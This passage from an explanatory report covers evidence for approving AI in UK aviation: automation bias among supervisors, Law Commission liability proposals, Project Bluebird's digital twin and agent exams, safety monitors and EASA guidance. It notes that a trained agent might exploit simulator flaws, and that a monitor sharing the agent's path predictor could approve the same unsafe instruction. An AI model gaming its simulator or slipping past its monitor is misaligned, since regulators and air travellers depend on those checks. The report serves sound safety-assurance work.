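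*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), however, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks that fitted their work, and the other studies with such experts found much weaker evidence of bias. Many of the studies that found bias used paid online participants with little reason to try hard. Pilots and controllers are more like the experts, so the radiologists' figures are probably a poor guide to the size of the effect in a cockpit or control room.

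Even a moderate effect matters for a safety case. Seven of the eight unaided pilots avoided Hanover, but only 11 of the 24 with AI support did. An applicant who used crews' unaided performance to estimate how often they catch a bad recommendation would be too optimistic. The applicant should measure that rate while crews are using the AI, after they have had time to get used to it.

Supervision by exception, which the CAA envisages for air traffic, is harder than the task in these experiments. The pilots had a specific decision to consider, whereas a supervisor may be watching several aircraft and waiting for the system to raise a problem. If the system fails to detect an aircraft, it will not alert the supervisor, and there will be no decision for it to explain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias in aviation and monitoring tasks includes overlooking problems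 that the system does not flag, as well as following bad advice. A display of everything the system is tracking would at least give the supervisor a chance to notice that an aircraft is missing.

Adding a second supervisor may not reduce automation bias much. *Check the box!*, a paper on this bias in recruitment, summarises older flight-simulator studies in which crews were as prone to it as people working alone. Making people responsible for overall performance or accuracy reduced the bias, as did telling them about it and encouraging them to verify. In an experiment with 2,784 people that the safety report describes, participants corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Supervisors are therefore likely to use an override more if it takes fewer actions.

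### Who is responsible when software flies the aircraft

In its final report of 20 May 2026, the Law Commission recommends keeping the current definition of a remote pilot, so that anyone who oversees an automated flight and can intervene is the remote pilot, even if they do so only in exceptional cases. A flight is autonomous only if no remote pilot can intervene. Some people in the industry had suggested a separate legal role of "flight supervisor" for someone who oversees many aircraft. The Law Commission decided that this role would be too hard to distinguish from a remote pilot's for now, and that a single clear distinction makes it easier to know who is responsible.

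On commercial flights, such as those carrying passengers, the remote pilot would take on the responsibilities of an aircraft's commander. If the CAA authorises one person to fly several aircraft at once, the Law Commission wants the rules to explicitly allow this. It did not propose a maximum number of aircraft. According to the full report, as quoted in Unmanned Airspace's *UK Law Commission publishes recommendations on law changes to drone/eVTOL autonomous operations*, more respondents than not favoured an upper limit, but most of those who did were against a fixed number.

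The definition depends on whether a person can intervene, not whether they are likely to notice that they should. Someone watching ten drones could be legally responsible for an error that the evidence on automation bias suggests they would often miss. The Law Commission lets the CAA decide whether to allow such operations, and says they would need extra safeguards. The CAA would therefore have to set the number of aircraft per person, the alerts and the override controls in its conditions for each operation.

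For flights in which nobody can intervene, the Law Commission would turn some of the pilot's duties into requirements for the aircraft. In the Specific Category, the operator would have to use a drone that can, among other things, avoid any risk of collision with crewed aircraft and stop a flight that endangers people. Whoever assures the drone's software would have to prove that it can do what the law previously required of a pilot. For passenger-carrying and other certified operations, the Law Commission thinks the pilot's responsibilities should broadly pass to the operator, but considers it too early for a formal recommendation. It expects the existing certification framework to work for less advanced AI, and does not expect more advanced AI to be approved for at least a decade.

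If an aircraft switches between autonomous and piloted flight, the rules would have to specify when it may do so and who is responsible before, during and after the change. These rules matter most when a system hands control back because it is in difficulty, as the person taking over may have only seconds to work out what is happening.

People injured in an accident can usually claim from the airline, operator or owner without proving that anyone was at fault. The Law Commission thinks this will continue to work for uncrewed aircraft. Claims against a manufacturer are less certain. Someone suing for negligence has to show a lack of reasonable care, which is hard if the developers followed good practice and nobody can say why the network failed. People can also claim for defective products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The Law Commission says that both areas of law need a general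 review in light of AI, and it began a separate project on product liability in 2025. But according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, considers English common law flexible enough for the courts to adapt it case by case to harm caused by AI.

The transport secretary was due to give the Law Commission an interim response within six months, by 20 November 2026, and a full response within a year. As of early December, the government does not appear to have published the interim response. It did announce a drone regulation unit, led by the Ministry of Defence, in the Budget of 28 October. Browning (2026) reported in *Defence takes focus in UK Budget's £400m drone commitment* that the unit will work across departments to reduce regulatory barriers and create clearer routes for testing autonomous systems.

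## What evidence could support an approval

The CAA has not yet published a detailed method for showing that a trained model is safe, so an applicant has to design its own case and persuade the regulator to accept it. Project Bluebird gives an idea of what such a case might contain for air traffic control. In this research project, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's main air traffic service provider, are developing AI agents that choose instructions for aircraft, and a simulator in which to train and test them. The CAA has not approved any of the agents to control traffic.

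### Building a simulator from real traffic

The simulator is a digital twin, a virtual copy of a real system, built from operational data and checked against it. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin of the 32 sectors of high-level airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages. The team had records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, including flight plans, controllers' instructions and radar positions about every six seconds.

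A user chooses which sectors an agent will control, and aircraft elsewhere follow their recorded paths. Inside the agent's sectors, the simulator has to calculate how aircraft would respond to the agent's instructions, which may differ from those given during the recorded flights.

That is difficult because controllers don't know how heavy an aircraft is or exactly how its pilot will fly a descent. The industry's standard model, the Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), predicts a single path for each type of aircraft. The Bluebird researchers kept BADA's physics but used machine learning to correct its figures for speed, thrust and drag. In a descent, for example, they write the drag D at height h as

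D(h) = μ(h) + α₁φ₁(h) + α₂φ₂(h) + …

Here μ is the average drag curve from past flights, each φ is a common way that flights differ from that average, and each α sets how strongly one flight shows that difference. The simulator draws the α values at random from a distribution that matches past flights, so two Boeing 737s can respond differently to the same instruction. Setting every α to zero gives an average path.

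Pepper and colleagues compared these average paths with BADA's on real descents by Boeing 737-800s in the week beginning 1 July 2019. The mean error in airspeed fell from about 23 knots to 17, and the mean error in rate of descent fell from 1,009 feet per minute to 566. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, give July to September 2019 as the model's training period, so the comparison overstates the model's accuracy unless the team left that week's flights out of the training data.

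The remaining error can add up to more than the minimum vertical separation of 1,000 feet. If an aircraft's rate of descent differed from the prediction by 566 feet per minute for two minutes, the aircraft would be over 1,000 feet from its predicted height. An agent has to learn to leave room for this error, and it would not learn to if every simulated aircraft flew exactly as predicted.

### Examining agents like trainee controllers

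NATS gives new controllers a five-month basic course that follows CAA requirements. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) adapts this course for AI agents. The agents can practise on about 30 exercises, but the researchers keep the three exam exercises hidden from them.

The researchers tested whether the twin reproduced the exams by feeding it the instructions that human trainees had given and comparing the resulting flight paths with the college's own. Mean errors were 0.17 to 0.26 nautical miles horizontally and 10 to 37 feet vertically. Between 92% and 100% of the aircraft stayed within the instructors' suggested limits of 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet, and the researchers checked the rest by hand.

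In the exam, instructors watch three half-hour runs and mark the agent on safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. The team left out radio communication and human factors. A certified assessor then gives a final grade for each skill, and an agent has to be satisfactory in all four to pass. Two agents, Falcon and Hawk, took the exam in 2025:

| Agent and exam | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
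|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The assessors recorded no loss of separation by either agent, yet both failed on safety. Trainees learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more. Hawk failed to do this six times and gave one unsafe instruction. Both agents would have scored perfectly on an automatic count of separation losses, which is a good reason to include expert judgement in the evidence.

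The experts also have to agree with each other. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). That is well above chance, and the instructors were about as consistent on agents as on humans. However, an applicant who used only one or two assessors would still get a noisy result.

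These grades provide little evidence about machine learning, because Hawk follows hand-written rules and Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm to search for good routes. The Bluebird team also has an agent that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, but that agent did not take part in the 2025 exams. When Hawk planned badly, its developers changed its rules to make it identify conflicts earlier. To fix a similar fault in a learned agent, developers would have to retrain it and then test everything again.

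Even an agent that passed the whole assessment would only match the first stage of a controller's training, so *Human-in-the-Loop Testing* is most useful to an applicant for its method. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) extends this method to another agent. That agent's assessment will also cover whether its reasoning is coherent and whether its instructions follow standard phraseology.

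### From claims to evidence

To show that the twin is good enough for this work, Keane and colleagues are writing an assurance case, a structured argument that connects an overall claim to evidence through a series of smaller claims. The CAA already recommends assurance cases for safety requirements, so its assessors would know the format. The overall claim is that the twin has "sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses", which here means training and testing agents. Accuracy is how closely its figures match real data, and fidelity is how realistically it represents the airspace. Eleven smaller claims support this, in four groups:

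| Part of the twin | What the team has to show | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The records are relevant, complete and correct | Searches for gaps in radar tracks; corrections where a system logged "descend when ready" as "descend now" |
| Virtual airspace | It represents and replays real traffic correctly, and can generate realistic new scenarios | Software tests; differences between replayed and recorded flights |
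| Path prediction | It matches the college's simulator, predicts average flights well and reflects how much flights vary | Position errors; comparisons with BADA; comparisons of simulated and real variation |
| Connection to agents | Messages arrive intact and on time, the twin can measure performance, and agents can explain their plans | Response times within a six-second radar update; separation and fuel figures; controllers' opinions of displayed plans |

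The claim that the predictor reflects real variation is too broad to test directly, so the researchers divide it by phase of flight and type of aircraft. One narrower claim is that simulated descents of 737-800s vary in the same way as real ones. The researchers then choose what to compare and explain why. For example, they compare the time an aircraft takes to reach the bottom of its descent, because controllers' systems use such predictions to work out which heights will be free.

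They then choose two measures of difference. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The Wasserstein distance is the average amount by which the simulated values would have to shift to match the real ones. Finally, they calculate both on flights held back from training. For the time to the bottom of descent, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.158, which means that the share of simulated flights that had finished descending differed from the real share by up to about 16 percentage points. The Wasserstein distance is 31.8 seconds.

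Keane and colleagues set no threshold for failure, because a sensible one would depend on the aircraft type and the amount of data. For now they consider whether the curves look similar and whether new versions of the model do better. Even with only about 150 flights in each group, a gap of 0.158 would be significant on a standard statistical test, so the two distributions are probably not identical, though they may not need to be. An assessor would want to know whether a shift of 32 seconds could make an agent's unsafe instruction look safe, which the distance alone does not show.

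The scenario generator, which uses a large language model to turn written requests into traffic scenarios, has a clearer pass mark. The researchers require it to score 100% on basic tests, such as producing the requested number of aircraft, from 2 to 30. OpenAI's GPT-5 achieved this once the software was allowed to report the model's mistakes back to it.

The assurance case is unfinished, and Keane and colleagues do not claim that the twin has met it. They also limit the case to accuracy and fidelity. For operational use, they would expect stricter thresholds and a deliberate search for ways the system could fail.

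### What a faithful simulator leaves unproved

If an agent mishandles two crossing aircraft in a faithful simulator, it would probably mishandle them in reality too. Developers can repeat the encounter thousands of times with different winds and pilot delays. The twin simulates a single sector at about 50 times real speed, so one copy could simulate 438,000 hours in a year. If no dangerous event occurred in those hours, the arithmetic used for flight testing would support a rate below about one in 146,000 hours with 95% confidence.

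However, that figure would apply only to traffic like the simulated traffic. The team excludes emergency and military flights from its data, so an agent could have a perfect record without ever being tested on an aircraft in distress. The twin cannot yet simulate holding patterns, and the safety evaluation does not yet cover radio failures or airspace incursions.

The records also show only how aircraft respond to human controllers. Falcon's solutions were less like the ones instructors teach, and an agent that learns by trial and error may find instructions that people rarely give. The researchers have the least data for checking the twin in those situations. The agent might learn to exploit a flaw in the simulator, for instance by relying on aircraft to level off sooner than real ones do. An applicant should therefore check the twin's fidelity in the situations the agent creates as well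 as those in the records. Keane and colleagues also question whether a regulator can assess the twin and an agent separately, since the combination may behave in ways that neither does alone.

Bluebird's researchers plan a "shadow" trial, in which agents would receive live traffic data but not control the aircraft. This would expose the agents to real conditions at little risk. But pilots would not follow the agents' instructions, so the trial could not show directly what effect those instructions would have.

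### Making less depend on the model

Applicants can also strengthen their case by designing the system to depend less on its machine-learned component. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) recommends this for UK military aviation. The notice took effect as guidance on 10 October 2025 and does not apply to civil applicants, but its technical advice is more specific than anything the CAA has published on the subject.

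The authority recommends that early applicants use the most appropriate training methods, such as supervised learning on large, high-quality datasets, then keep the model fixed and use it only within a defined operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is meant to work. Applicants can add safety monitors, built by traditional methods, to limit what the whole system can do. The authority warns that adaptive systems would bring "significant certification challenges" if they performed safety-related functions. It also considers testing AI in all foreseeable conditions infeasible, and does not accept testing as a substitute for development assurance.

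Suppose an air traffic agent gives a dangerous instruction once every 10,000 hours. If a monitor blocks 999 out of 1,000 of these, one gets through every 10 million hours. The monitor only has to check whether the instruction would keep aircraft far enough apart. This is much simpler than choosing the instruction, so engineers have a better chance of verifying the monitor by conventional means.

The calculation depends on the monitor catching 99.9% of the errors the agent actually makes. If the agent and the monitor use the same path predictor, and it predicts that an aircraft will level off sooner than it does, the agent may give a dangerous instruction and the monitor may approve it for the same reason. The monitor needs a separate predictor, or margins wide enough to allow for the predictor's errors. It also has to check the traffic continuously, because an agent can cause a loss of separation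 by giving no instruction.

False alarms are a problem too. If the agent gives 60 instructions an hour and the monitor wrongly blocks 1% of the safe ones, somebody has to deal with a false alarm about every 100 minutes. The system also needs a safe alternative when the monitor blocks an output. A runway camera can blank its display and leave the pilots to land as usual, but aircraft in a busy sector still need instructions, possibly from a controller who has only been watching.

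### EASA's learning assurance

EASA gives more detail on how to develop the model itself. The basis is its 2024 concept paper, EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. For machine learning, EASA turns this into a W by adding stages for data and training. Applied to the runway camera, this "learning assurance" would involve roughly the following steps:

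1. Define the operational design domain, for example the light, visibility, distances and runway widths the camera must handle.
2. Collect and label pictures, and show that they are accurate and cover those conditions.
3. Train the model, keeping separate pictures for training, tuning and testing.
4. Test the trained model on pictures that it has not seen.
5. Put the model into the software that will fly, and verify it again there.
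6. Monitor its performance in service.

For the second step, Keane and colleagues describe a method suggested by EASA, in which developers divide the domain into cells, such as "dusk, light rain, narrow runway, 2 to 3 kilometres away", and check that each contains enough examples. This would reveal missing snow pictures, as long as snow was on the list of conditions. Six conditions in five bands each produce 15,625 cells, which would require 312,500 pictures at 20 per cell. Ten conditions would require about 195 million pictures. Developers therefore have to keep the list short, and a condition they leave out, such as dirt on the lens, never shows up as an empty cell.

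The work required also depends on the system's role and risk. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) distinguished AI that assists people (Level 1), AI that acts under human oversight (Level 2) and AI that operates with little or no human intervention (Level 3). EASA also thinks an AI-based tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but should be qualified in proportion to the risk if people rely on it unchecked. By that reasoning, Bluebird's twin would need qualification if an applicant used its results as safety evidence without checking them another way.

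According to Keane and colleagues, EASA regards learning in real time as incompatible with current certification. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on EASA's newest concept paper, reports that EASA would allow ready-made models, such as large language models, only under strict limits on how critical their task is. According to the essay, EASA might also lower an AI system's required assurance level by one if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures.

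Much of this is still a proposal. In November 2025, EASA published draft specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. It expects them to maintain the current level of safety. In June 2026, it released a third version of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. This version adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems (EASA, 2026).

| | CAA | Military Aviation Authority | EASA |
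|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Civil strategy; guidance due in early 2027 | Military guidance, in effect | Concept papers and draft specifications |
| Learning in service | Focus on frozen models; online learning not ruled out | Fixed models recommended; adaptive ones hard to certify | Incompatible with current certification |
| Operating conditions | Predictability depends on them, but no method for defining them | A defined operational design domain | Separate domains for the system and the model |
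| Risk | Approval of the whole system, with demands that rise with risk | Designs that make the learned part less critical | Assurance levels, with proposed limits on critical uses of ready-made models |
| Evidence about the model | No detailed method yet | Agreed with each applicant | Learning assurance |

### Whether to wait for international standards

Two industry bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States, are writing a joint standard for developing and approving aviation products that contain AI. The CAA has good reasons to wait for it. Manufacturers sell to many countries, and a separate British test could force them to prove the same camera safe twice. If the CAA set its own thresholds now, it might also choose badly, because Bluebird's researchers can't yet say how closely simulated descents have to match real ones. EASA's guidance has expanded considerably in two years.

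Developers have to decide now what data to collect. If a later standard requires the visibility and runway width for every picture, a company that did not record them may have to repeat its flights. Pepper and colleagues found high-level principles from regulators but no detailed published standards for machine learning or digital twins in air traffic management. The Bluebird team mostly followed EASA, expecting the CAA to align with it.

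EASA's guidance is an imperfect substitute. Keane and colleagues place Bluebird's agents between Levels 2 and 3, but EASA's 2024 concept paper covers only Levels 1 and 2. The version proposed in June 2026 is the first to cover Level 3 and reinforcement learning. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, proposes its own tables for defining operational domains because developers have no further guidance.

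The CAA could guide applicants without first writing a full standard, as the Military Aviation Authority does. The MAA directs applicants to EASA's work and to a University of York method for building ML safety cases, and asks them to agree an approach with it early on. The CAA could do this for civil aviation and adopt the joint standard later. Assessors would have to spend time on each application, and early applicants might have to redo some work when the standard arrived, but those applicants would know which evidence the CAA was willing to consider before they paid to collect it.
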